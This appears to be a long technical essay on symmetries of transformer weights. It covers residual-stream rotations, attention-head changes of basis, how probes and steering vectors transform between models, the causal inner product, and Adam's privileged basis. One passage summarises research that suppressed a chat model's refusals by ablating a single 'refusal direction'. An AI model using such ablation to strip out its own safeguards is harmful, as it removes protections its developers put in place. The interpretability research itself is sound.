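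What remains is still large. A $d\times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries. Orthogonality requires each of the $d$ columns to have length 1 and each of the $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of columns to be perpendicular, which leaves

$$d^2-d-\frac{d(d-1)}2=\frac{d(d-1)}2$$

dimensions of freedom, one for each pair of axes that a rotation can mix. At width 4,096 that is 8,386,560, or about half of the 16,777,216 dimensions that all invertible matrices would offer. A model that keeps LayerNorm has 8,382,465 dimensions of rotation.

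Ruling out stretches matters for comparing angles, because a stretch can make perpendicular directions oblique. If the stream could be stretched without changing the model's function, the angle between two directions in it would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model's function fixes the angles they measure, so those angles can be meaningfully compared across models. Training with the Adam optimizer can still favor particular axes, although the function does not. They also point out that normalization constrains each model separately, so it cannot explain why a rotation would approximately carry directions from one separately trained model to another, as it does in their steering experiments.

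Other architectures restrict the stream differently. In one video network, a ReLU acts on the stream itself after every addition, so an invertible matrix $M$ with columns $m_1,\dots,m_d$ has to satisfy $\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx)=M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $x$ is 1 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, this gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)=m_i$, so no column has a negative entry. Setting another coordinate $j$ to $-1$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_i-m_j)=m_i$, so $m_j$ must be zero wherever $m_i$ is positive. Each row and column therefore has exactly one positive entry, which means $M$ can only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors.

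### Compressing a model by rotating it first

Ashkboos and colleagues used the rotation to make models smaller. They ran sample text through a model, computed the principal components of the stream (perpendicular directions, sorted by how much the activations vary along them), and rotated the stream to align its coordinates with those directions. The rotation alone doesn't change the outputs. They then deleted the coordinates with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

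How well the deletion works depends heavily on the choice of axes. Removing the columns or rows with the smallest norm without rotating first raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text, where lower is better) into the thousands after only a few deletions. With the rotation, removing a quarter of the coordinates of Llama-2 70B raised perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. Across five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, that model kept 96% of its average accuracy without further training and 99% after a little fine-tuning. For the much smaller Phi-2, the figures were 87% and 90%.

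These numbers depend on the sample text. The figures without fine-tuning come from rotations computed on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. With rotations computed on Wikipedia articles, Llama-2 70B kept 91% of its accuracy and Phi-2 kept 75%. Evidently, activations can hardly vary along a direction on one kind of text even though that direction matters on another.

Numerical precision also matters, because the symmetry is exact only in exact arithmetic. With a smaller text sample, the sliced 70B model had a perplexity of 4.89 with principal components computed in double precision and 7.01 in single precision.

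### Changes of basis inside an attention head

An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position in the text. For normalized stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the score that determines how much position $i$ takes from position $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

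where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key. A softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j$ to the stream.

The query and key matrices appear only in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so replacing $W_Q$ with $GW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(G^{-1})^\top W_K$ leaves the attention scores unchanged for any invertible $d_k\times d_k$ matrix $G$. The output depends linearly on the values once the attention weights are fixed, so another invertible matrix $H$ can turn $W_V$ into $HW_V$ and $W_O$ into $W_OH^{-1}$ without changing the output. With 128 coordinates per head, the choices of $G$ and $H$ each have 16,384 dimensions. In a model with 32 layers of 32 such heads, the total is 33,554,432 dimensions, about four times as many as the rotations of a residual stream of width 4,096 have.

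In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) compare heads through the two products, so they do not have to choose $G$ and $H$. Heads also have no natural order, because the block sums their outputs. If a block has more heads than it needs, two heads with the same attention weights can split one head's output between them, much like the split ReLU unit in the previous section.

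Even the simplest of these changes, multiplying a head's query matrix by $c$ and dividing its key matrix by $c$, can mislead someone who inspects the weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) studied ranking heads by the size of their gradients (how strongly the loss responds to small changes in their weights) and deleting the lowest-ranked heads. The rescaling divides the query gradient by $c$ and multiplies the key gradient by $c$. If the gradients are nonzero, suitable choices of $c$ for each head can produce any ranking without changing the model's predictions.

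In one test, Kim wrote a sentiment classifier in two ways that computed the same function, then deleted the 22 heads that ranked lowest in each version. The two lists differed in four heads. After the deletions, one version classified 94.84% of the validation examples correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to chance for two classes. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons.

### Rotary positions, shared keys and gated layers

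Current language models modify this textbook form of attention, and some of the changes remove symmetries. Rotary position encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. The matrix $G$ must then commute with all of these rotations. *GaugeQuant* (2026) derives that the only rotations that satisfy this condition are independent rotations within each pair. We can also multiply each pair of query coordinates by some factor if we divide the matching key coordinates by it. With one angle and one factor per pair, a head with 128 coordinates has 128 dimensions of freedom instead of 16,384. Rotary encoding doesn't change the values, so it doesn't restrict $H$.

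In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must use the same $G$, and their output matrices must all compensate for the same $H$. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore fits a single query-key rotation per group when aligning two models. In a model with rotary encoding, an unrestricted rotation of this kind would change the attention scores. Grouping also limits reordering, because a query head cannot leave its group. Arranging 32 heads in eight groups of four reduces the number of possible orders from about $2.6\times10^{35}$ to about $4.4\times10^{15}$.

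Gated feedforward layers, by contrast, bring back a symmetry that many ungated ones lack. The common SwiGLU layer computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. SiLU does not let scaling factors through. But the up branch has no activation function, so, as Kim notes, one can multiply a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and divide the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$, with the gate unchanged. The factor may even be negative, so the sign of a hidden unit in such a layer is arbitrary. Reordering still works if the gate, up and down matrices all follow the same order. A general rotation of the hidden units does not, since the preceding weights cannot absorb it.

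### Do the four classes nest?

Theus and colleagues sort these transformations into four classes:

| Class | Matrices | Their examples | Where they use it in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | A single 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | GELU, sigmoid, softmax, tanh | Hidden units of feedforward layers |
| Semi-permutation | Nonnegative columns that sum to 1, with at most one positive entry per row | ReLU, LayerNorm, multi-head attention | Attention heads |
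| Orthogonal | $Q^\top Q=I$ | RMSNorm | Residual stream |
| Invertible | Any matrix of full rank | Linear layers | Query-key and value-output products |

They describe each class as a strict subset of the one below it. This is wrong for semi-permutations, which need not be orthogonal. Splitting a ReLU unit into two copies, each with half the incoming weights and bias, corresponds to a semi-permutation with two rows and the single column $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The entries sum to 1, but the column has length $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. An orthogonal matrix needs columns of length 1, even in the rectangular version they use to match a narrow model to a wider one.

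The claim is still false if only square matrices are allowed. With as many rows as columns and at most one positive entry per row, each column has exactly one positive entry, which must equal 1. Every square semi-permutation is therefore a permutation, so the first inclusion is not strict. Their appendix claims only that permutation matrices are orthogonal and that orthogonal matrices are invertible, which is correct. The mistake does not affect their alignment method, since the matrices it fits to attention heads are square and the algorithm rounds them to permutations.

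The table's examples also need care. Semi-permutations rely on the identity $f(x)=f(\alpha x)+f((1-\alpha)x)$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. ReLU satisfies this identity, but LayerNorm does not, because shrinking its input leaves its output practically unchanged, so the right-hand side is about twice the left for $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. The table also omits the sign flips of tanh units and the positive rescaling of ReLU units, so it is an incomplete list of the symmetries each component allows.

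### One rotation for all layers

To align two small six-layer vision transformers, Theus and colleagues look for one $256\times256$ orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream. For each layer, they also look for one permutation of the 512 feedforward units and another of the 8 attention heads. The stream has a single matrix because skip connections carry it past each block unchanged.

Suppose the stream has rotation $Q_1$ before a block and $Q_2$ after it. The block can write its output as $Q_2y$, but the skip connection has no weights to adjust, so it still adds $Q_1h$. The sum $Q_1h+Q_2y$ equals $Q_2(h+y)$ only if $Q_1h=Q_2h$. Because every block adds to the same vector, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix have to share one rotation, as *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) also explains. The hidden units of a feedforward layer, however, connect only to the matrices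 directly before and after them, so reordering them has no effect outside the block. The same is true of reordering a block's attention heads or changing the basis inside a head.

Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this restriction because they wanted a separate rotation for each block, as the principal components of the stream differ from block to block. They had to insert an extra matrix, $Q_2Q_1^\top$ in the notation used here, into every skip connection. Before slicing, the enlarged network computes the same function as the original, but its architecture is different, so the transformation is not a weight-space symmetry.

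The restriction also gives a test for whether one transformer is a rotated copy of another. If it is, the same rotation must map the original's residual stream onto the copy's at both layer 5 and layer 20. If no single rotation fits both layers, the two networks differ by more than a rotation of the stream.

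## How the description of a goal changes with the coordinates

Suppose network B is a relabeled copy of network A. At some layer, wherever A's activation is $h$, B's is $gh$ for a known invertible matrix $g$. The description of a goal found in A must be converted to B's coordinates before it applies to B, and the conversion for readouts differs from the one for steering directions.

### The two rules

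A steering direction is the change an edit makes to an activation. If the edit takes A from $h$ to $h+v$, it has to take B from $gh$ to $g(h+v)=gh+gv$. So steering directions transform as $v\to gv$.

To give the same score after the change of coordinates, a readout with weights $w$ needs new weights $w'$ that satisfy $w'\cdot(gh)=w\cdot h$ for every $h$. The left side equals $(g^\top w')\cdot h$, so $g^\top w'=w$ and readouts transform as $w\to(g^{-1})^\top w$. This is de Blanc's rule again, with $g^{-1}$ in place of $\phi$. A nonlinear score $U$ likewise becomes $U(g^{-1}z)$ for an activation $z$ of B.

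The two rules also preserve the pairing $w\cdot v$, which is the amount that one unit of steering adds to the score:

$$w'\cdot v'=w^\top g^{-1}g\,v=w\cdot v$$

For an example, let $g$ double the first coordinate and halve the second.

| | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $h$ | $(3,\,1)$ | $(6,\,0.5)$ |
| Steering direction $v$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $(2,\,0.5)$ |
| Readout $w$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,2)$ |
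| Score $w\cdot h$ | 4 | 4 |
| Pairing $w\cdot v$ | 2 | 2 |

If we transform the readout as if it were a steering direction, we get $(2,0.5)$, and the score becomes $2\times6+0.5\times0.5=12.25$. The opposite mistake, transforming the steering direction as if it were a readout, adds $(0.5,2)$ to B's activation. This is equivalent to adding $(0.25,4)$ in A, which is almost entirely along the second axis, while the intended edit changes both of A's coordinates equally.

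If the map between the networks also adds an offset, $h\to gh+t$, the offset cancels out of every difference, so the steering rule stays the same. The readout's constant changes from $b$ to $b-w'\cdot t$.

Steering directions and readouts follow the same rule when $(g^{-1})^\top=g$, that is, when $g$ is orthogonal. This includes reorderings, sign flips and rotations of the residual stream. It excludes the rescaling of ReLU units, since multiplying a unit's activation by $c$ multiplies that entry of a steering direction by $c$ but divides that entry of a readout by $c$.

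No invertible matrix can map between two networks of different widths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit one map in each direction. They use the forward map to transfer vectors that write to the residual stream, and the transpose of the reverse map to transfer vectors that read from it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call these two rules the steering law and the probe law, and find that readouts and steering directions do not transfer equally well.

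### Why a readout does not determine a steering direction

Researchers often steer a model by fitting a probe and adding its weights to the activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning a readout, such as a probe's weights, into a nonzero steering direction gives equivalent answers in every coordinate system.

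Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose a rule turns the readout $(1,0)$ into the steering direction $(p,q)$, and change coordinates with

$$g=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\k&m\end{pmatrix},\qquad m\neq0$$

This leaves the readout at $(1,0)$, so the rule must still return $(p,q)$. But a steering direction must become $g(p,q)=(p,\;kp+mq)$. These two vectors are equal for every $k$ and every nonzero $m$ only if $p=q=0$.

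Something else has to supply the missing information, and data can do it. Take a set of activations with a concept present and a set with it absent. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between their means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each set. After a change of coordinates these become $g\Delta\mu$ and $g\Sigma g^\top$, so the mean difference follows the steering rule. The Fisher discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, a standard formula for separating two classes, becomes

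$$(g\Sigma g^\top)^{-1}g\Delta\mu=(g^{-1})^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

which is the readout rule. With fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and researchers add a multiple of the identity matrix to it first. The result then follows the readout rule only for rotations and reflections.

The distinction also matters within a single network. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions lying between these two extremes in three language models, holding side effects on unrelated text fixed. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

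Gradients are also readouts, although people often use them for steering. Murphy and Brostow assign each word the vector that, to first order, most increases the model's tendency to produce that word per unit of length. They point out that these vectors change by $(g^{-1})^\top$. Under a general $g$, a step's length depends on the coordinates, so the steepest direction does too. In the example above, the steepest direction for the score is $(1,1)$ in A, but B's steepest direction corresponds to $(0.25,4)$ in A. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, the coordinates can differ only by rotations and reflections, which preserve length, so adding such a vector doesn't cause this problem.

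Deleting a direction from an activation needs both roles at once, one to measure how much is there and one to subtract it:

$$h\to h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot v}\,v$$

Arditi and co-authors (2024) suppressed a chat model's refusals by deleting a single direction in this way, using the same vector for $w$ and $v$. They also added the vector to activations to induce refusal. Yao and colleagues object that the two experiments concern different mathematical objects, since only the addition depends on the vector's length.

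### What survives a change of coordinates

The table shows which facts about a goal stay the same when its readouts and steering directions change by the correct rules. "Yes" means that every transformation in the column preserves the fact.

| Fact | Reordering | Reordering and sign flips | Reordering and positive rescaling | Rotations and reflections | All invertible maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
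| Score of an activation, $w\cdot h$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of steering on a score, $w\cdot v$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether directions are linearly independent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of a direction | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Angle between two steering directions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Number of units involved (sparsity) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
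| Sign of a unit's weight | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Which numbered unit is involved | No | No | No | No | No |

The statement "unit 17 tracks progress" means nothing in another network, where the units may be in a different order. "A single unit tracks progress" is meaningful in a hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units, but in a freely rotatable residual stream its truth depends on the choice of axes as well as the goal. The statement "these two goals point in perpendicular directions" stays true when the residual stream is rotated, but may become false when the units of a ReLU layer are rescaled.

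The right column can differ between two places in the same network. Yao and colleagues give the example of attention. A query is in effect a readout that scores keys, so a change of basis inside a head follows the two rules. It is invisible in the residual stream, yet it can stretch the keys. (François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations here, because they apply the same matrix to both queries and keys.)

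The model's function therefore doesn't determine the angles between keys. Rotary encoding restricts which coordinate changes preserve the function, but each pair of coordinates can still be scaled separately. For example, the keys $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1,0)$ are perpendicular, but tripling their first pair of coordinates and dividing the matching query coordinates by 3 raises their cosine to 0.8 without changing any attention score.

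This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two copies of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens and then behave differently. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two keys by

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=\mathbb E_q\big[\big(q\cdot(k_1-k_2)\big)^2\big]$$

where the average runs over the queries that actually occur. The formula contains only pairings, so it gives the same answer in every copy.

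### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a way of measuring angles that does not depend on the coordinates. It works at the final layer of a language model, where a context $x$ has a vector $\lambda(x)$, each word $y$ has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$. For any invertible matrix $g$, changing $\lambda$ to $g\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to $(g^{-1})^\top\gamma$ does not change any of the probabilities. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot favor one choice of $g$ over another.

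They define concepts through pairs of words that differ in one respect. For "king" and "queen",

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

If the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" points in the same direction as the differences for other such pairs, this shared direction $w_1$ is a readout for the concept of sex. The matching steering direction $v_1$ should change this concept without changing any concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Sex and language are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot make both changes.

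A causal inner product is a symmetric positive definite matrix $M$ for which $w_1^\top Mw_2=0$ whenever the concepts with readouts $w_1$ and $w_2$ are separable. Multiplying $w_1$ by $M$ also gives a positive multiple of the first concept's steering direction $v_1$, provided that $w_1$ and the readouts of $d-1$ concepts separable from the first form a basis of the $d$-dimensional space. The vectors that have zero pairing with those $d-1$ readouts form a line, which contains both $Mw_1$ and $v_1$. They point the same way because both have a positive pairing with $w_1$.

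To estimate $M$, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Even then, the orthogonality conditions leave $d$ numbers in $M$ undetermined. They say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they choose them so that $M=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. Under a change of coordinates, this matrix becomes $gMg^\top$, so $w_1^\top Mw_2$ stays the same and $Mw_1$ transforms as a steering vector does.

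They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and found a shared direction for all but one. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under $M$. The main exceptions were related concepts, such as different verb endings. They could also steer the model's output. After "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Later work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still uses this inner product.

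The orthogonality is weaker evidence than it looks. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so unrelated concepts would look nearly perpendicular anyway. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Part of the steering evidence has the same weakness. Male-to-female steering left the log odds of "King" against "king" unchanged, but at the final layer any change in those log odds is itself an inner product under $M$ between the steered concept and the difference of the two words.

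Invariance alone is also a weak argument for this choice. The inverse covariance of any set of readout-type vectors that follow the same rule would give angles that don't change with the coordinates. In Llama-2, the RMSNorm just before the unembedding matrix limits the possible coordinate changes to rotations and reflections, which preserve ordinary angles too. The proposal's distinctive claim is that its angles track which concepts can vary independently.

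Three of the same researchers later moved away from a single fixed matrix. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe to an activation a "type mismatch". They also note that constant log odds between two words do not keep the words' probabilities constant, because the other words change too. Their method takes small steps $\Delta\lambda$ that solve

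$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta\lambda=\varepsilon w$$

where the covariance weights each word by its current probability, so the same readout gives different steering directions at different activations. In tests on a language model and an image-text model, this disturbed unrelated outputs less than adding the probe directly. Both versions of the theory apply to the softmax layer, while most steering takes place in earlier layers.

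### Every exact map gives the same scores

So far $g$ has been known. Often more than one transformation turns A into B, and a goal then has several candidate translations. When B is an exact symmetry image of A, all of them agree on every input. The following result is the author's own derivation, not a published theorem. It needs these conditions:

- B's weights are an exact image of A's, so $\theta_B=g_0\cdot\theta_A$ for some $g_0$ in a symmetry group $G$. Computing the same function is not enough, as the reversed ReLU networks showed.
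- Both networks receive the same inputs, encoded in the same way.
- At the layer in question, each $g$ in $G$ changes activations by a fixed invertible matrix $\rho(g)$, the same for every input. Writing $h_\theta(x)$ for the activation, this means $h_{g\cdot\theta}(x)=\rho(g)\,h_\theta(x)$.
- The goal is a score $U$ that depends only on the activation at that layer, and its translation is $U_g(z)=U(\rho(g)^{-1}z)$.
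- The arithmetic is exact, and neither network adds random noise.

Call $g$ admissible if $g\cdot\theta_A=\theta_B$. For any admissible $g$,

$$(g_0^{-1}g)\cdot\theta_A=g_0^{-1}\cdot\theta_B=\theta_A$$

so $s=g_0^{-1}g$ belongs to the stabilizer of A, and $g=g_0s$. Conversely, $g_0s$ is admissible for every $s$ in the stabilizer. The admissible maps therefore form the set

$$g_0\,\mathrm{Stab}(\theta_A)=\{g_0s: s\cdot\theta_A=\theta_A\}$$

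which algebraists call a coset. If the stabilizer contains only the do-nothing transformation, there is one admissible map and one translation.

Now give both networks an input $x$. Since $\theta_B=g\cdot\theta_A$, B's activation is $\rho(g)h_A(x)$, and the translated score is

$$U_g(h_B(x))=U\big(\rho(g)^{-1}\rho(g)\,h_A(x)\big)=U(h_A(x))$$

The right side does not contain $g$, so every admissible map gives the same score on every input, not just those in a test set. Two translations can differ only on activations that no input produces. The argument does not apply to networks that receive different inputs or compute functions that are only approximately equal.

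Any two admissible maps send $h_A(x)$ to the same $h_B(x)$ for every $x$. Since $\rho(g)$ is linear, they also agree on the linear span of A's reachable activations. Translated scores can therefore differ only outside the linear span of B's reachable activations.

Steering directions need one more condition. The layers after the edit must respect the symmetry at every activation, whether or not an input can produce it. If $F$ is the function these layers compute, the condition is $F_B(\rho(g)z)=F_A(z)$ for every $z$. Reordering, sign flips, rescaling and rotation of the stream all satisfy it. Then

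$$F_B\big(h_B(x)+\rho(g)v\big)=F_A\big(h_A(x)+v\big)$$

for every admissible $g$. Two maps may translate $v$ into different vectors, but both vectors change B's output in exactly the same way.

### Two duplicate units

Let A be the network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, whose first two units are duplicates. Let B be the same network with the third unit moved to the front. At $x=4$, A's activation is $(4,4,3)$ and B's is $(3,4,4)$, and both output 23. Counting only reorderings, A's stabilizer has two members, the identity and the swap of the duplicates, so there are two admissible maps from A to B.

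Suppose the goal in A is the readout $(1,0,0)$. One map translates it to $(0,1,0)$ and the other to $(0,0,1)$. These two readouts give the same score on every input, such as 4 at $x=4$, because the duplicate units always have equal values. They disagree on the activation $(3,5,4)$, where the scores are 5 and 4. No input produces that activation, but adding 1 to B's second unit at $x=4$ does. The network's weights don't determine which score is right, because swapping the duplicates in A leaves A unchanged.

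Translating two parts of a goal with different maps can also cause errors. In A, the steering direction $(1,0,0)$ raises the score of the readout $(1,0,0)$ by 1. If one map turns the readout into $(0,1,0)$ and the other turns the steering direction into $(0,0,1)$, steering no longer raises the score. B's output still rises from 23 to 24, as A's would, so checking outputs would not reveal the error. Using the same map for both parts avoids the error.

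*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching the activation produced by any prompt. The proof applies to language models with smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary training, and to steering vectors made from differences of means. Even a vector built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

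Their theorem does not imply that translations of a goal disagree after steering, because an unreachable activation can still lie in the span of reachable ones. A difference of means always lies in that span. In the example, it has equal entries for the two duplicates, so adding it keeps their values equal and the translated readouts still agree. The readouts can disagree only if an edit moves the activation out of the span, for example by changing one duplicate alone. In their maze experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single number inside the network by hand, which is the kind of edit that could cause such a disagreement.

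If the stabilizer is finite, averaging the readout over it removes the ambiguity. Averaging $(1,0,0)$ over the two members gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which gives the same score as $(1,0,0)$ on every input and has only one translation, $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. That translation gives 4.5 on the activation $(3,5,4)$. This value is a convention, much like the even split that de Blanc's program found for the middle cell of the corridor.

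## What the optimizer and a shared starting point fix

Two weight settings related by a symmetry compute the same function, but they may compute different functions after the same further training. Whether they stay equivalent depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

### Gradient descent preserves rotations

Let a symmetry act on the weights as a matrix $g$, so that the training loss satisfies $L(g\theta)=L(\theta)$. Differentiating both sides gives

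$$\nabla L(g\theta)=(g^{-1})^\top\nabla L(\theta)$$

which is the rule for readouts from the previous section. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size $\eta$. If $g$ is orthogonal, then $(g^{-1})^\top=g$, and a step from $g\theta$ leads to

$$g\theta-\eta\,g\nabla L(\theta)=g\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

If both runs see the same data in the same order, they remain images of each other and compute the same function after every step. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) give this argument for rotations of the whole parameter space and note that it also holds with momentum.

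It fails for the rescaling of ReLU units, which is not orthogonal. On positive inputs, the network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ depends only on the product $aw$, so a copy with $w=a=1$ and a copy with $w=2$, $a=0.5$ both start with slope 1. If the derivative of the loss with respect to $aw$, times the step size, is 0.1, then after one step the first copy has $w=a=0.9$ and slope 0.81, while the second has $w=1.95$, $a=0.3$ and slope 0.585.

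### Adam preserves only reorderings and sign flips

Variants of the Adam optimizer have dominated the training of large language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is $1$ or $-1$ for every weight with a nonzero gradient, apart from a tiny constant in the denominator.

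Adam breaks the rotation symmetry. Leaving out the minus sign for descent, if the gradient is $(3,4)$, Adam's first step is along $(1,1)$. The earlier rotation of the residual stream turns the gradient into $(-1.4,4.8)$, so Adam's step in the rotated coordinates is along $(-1,1)$. Rotating that step back gives $(0.2,1.4)$, which is a different direction from $(1,1)$. Gradient descent would step along $(3,4)$ in both cases, once the rotated step is converted back to the original coordinates.

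Adam preserves signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Reordering the weights moves each weight's running averages with it, and squaring the gradients removes their signs. Training with Adam therefore preserves the usual symmetries of tanh units, but not general rotations of the residual stream or of the axes inside an attention head.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) measured how much this matters. The task was to recover a 40×40 matrix of rank 3 from too few linear measurements to determine all its entries. The model was a product $UV^\top$, which stays the same when $U$ and $V$ are rotated together. For each of twelve problems, Singh trained from one starting point, a signed permutation of it, and four random dense rotations of it, which mix all the coordinates. The permutations and rotations moved the starting weights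 almost equally far. The table gives the resulting change in the fitted matrix, relative to its size.

| Optimizer | Signed permutation | Dense rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | $5.0\times10^{-16}$ | 0.332 |
| Gradient descent | $5.6\times10^{-16}$ | $8.3\times10^{-16}$ |
| Adam with one scale shared by all weights | $4.0\times10^{-16}$ | $7.1\times10^{-16}$ |

The values near $10^{-16}$ are rounding error. Adam's solutions after a dense rotation fitted the measurements as well as its solutions without the rotation. The two differed by only about four parts in a million on those measurements, but by a third as whole matrices. So a choice of coordinates that had no effect on the initial function led to models that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere. Neither choice gave solutions that were systematically closer to the true matrix.

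Singh found the same effect in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Two copies started with identical outputs, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each head. Under Adam, their outputs separated at the first step, and the gap was about four orders of magnitude larger than between two copies that differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$. By the end of training, the rotated and original copies' query-key products $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, the rotated copy stayed as close to the original as rounding error allows.

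Rotating the inputs can have similar effects. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, used Adam to train a network with one hidden layer to separate two classes of points in a plane. The network learned a bent boundary close to the best possible one. When they rotated the data by $\pi/32$ (less than six degrees), it learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent finds. The problem is stylized, and their proof covers a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient, but the result suggests that two networks could learn different rules because their sensors encode the same scene along different axes.

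### Preferred axes in the residual stream

If Adam depends on the axes in which a program stores the weights, those axes might affect the trained model. Elhage and colleagues looked for such an effect in a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of width 1,280. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took values above 6 in magnitude, far out in the tails of the distribution.

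A more general test uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. If the model stored its features along random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured values were far higher. After a random rotation of the same activations they were almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails belong to the original axes. (A kurtosis of 3 would not prove that no axes are special, because the features themselves could be normally distributed.)

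They then tested possible causes of the large values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained weights barely changed the loss, which is evidence that the model does not depend on rounding error. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need preferred axes to work.

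When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates where the layers store their weights, but not in the stream. When every connection to the stream had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished. This pattern suggests that the optimizer causes the tails, and Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed them to Adam. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* adds the missing comparison between optimizers. A language model with 12 million parameters also developed the large values when trained with Adam, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent.

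The stored axes can also help training. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates that mixed all the weights of a network. This slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%, but barely affected a ResNet-50 image classifier. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did no harm. Elhage and colleagues' rotations never mixed weights from different matrices, which may be why they did no harm either.

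Some newer optimizers avoid this dependence. Singh shows that Muon, for example, preserves rotations. However, Gong and colleagues note that people who train with such optimizers commonly still use Adam-style updates for the embeddings and the output matrix. Those matrices also read from or write to the residual stream, so a model trained this way could still acquire preferred axes.

### A special axis is not a shared label

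If one training run puts an unusually large feature on coordinate 17 of the residual stream, Adam gives us no reason to expect the same feature on coordinate 17 in a second run.

Training usually starts from weights drawn independently from a distribution centered on zero. In a model with RMSNorm, swapping coordinates 17 and 803 throughout the network turns one set of starting weights into another that is equally likely. Adam preserves the swap, so training on the same data produces the same model, except with the feature on coordinate 803 instead of 17. The same argument applies to the feature's sign.

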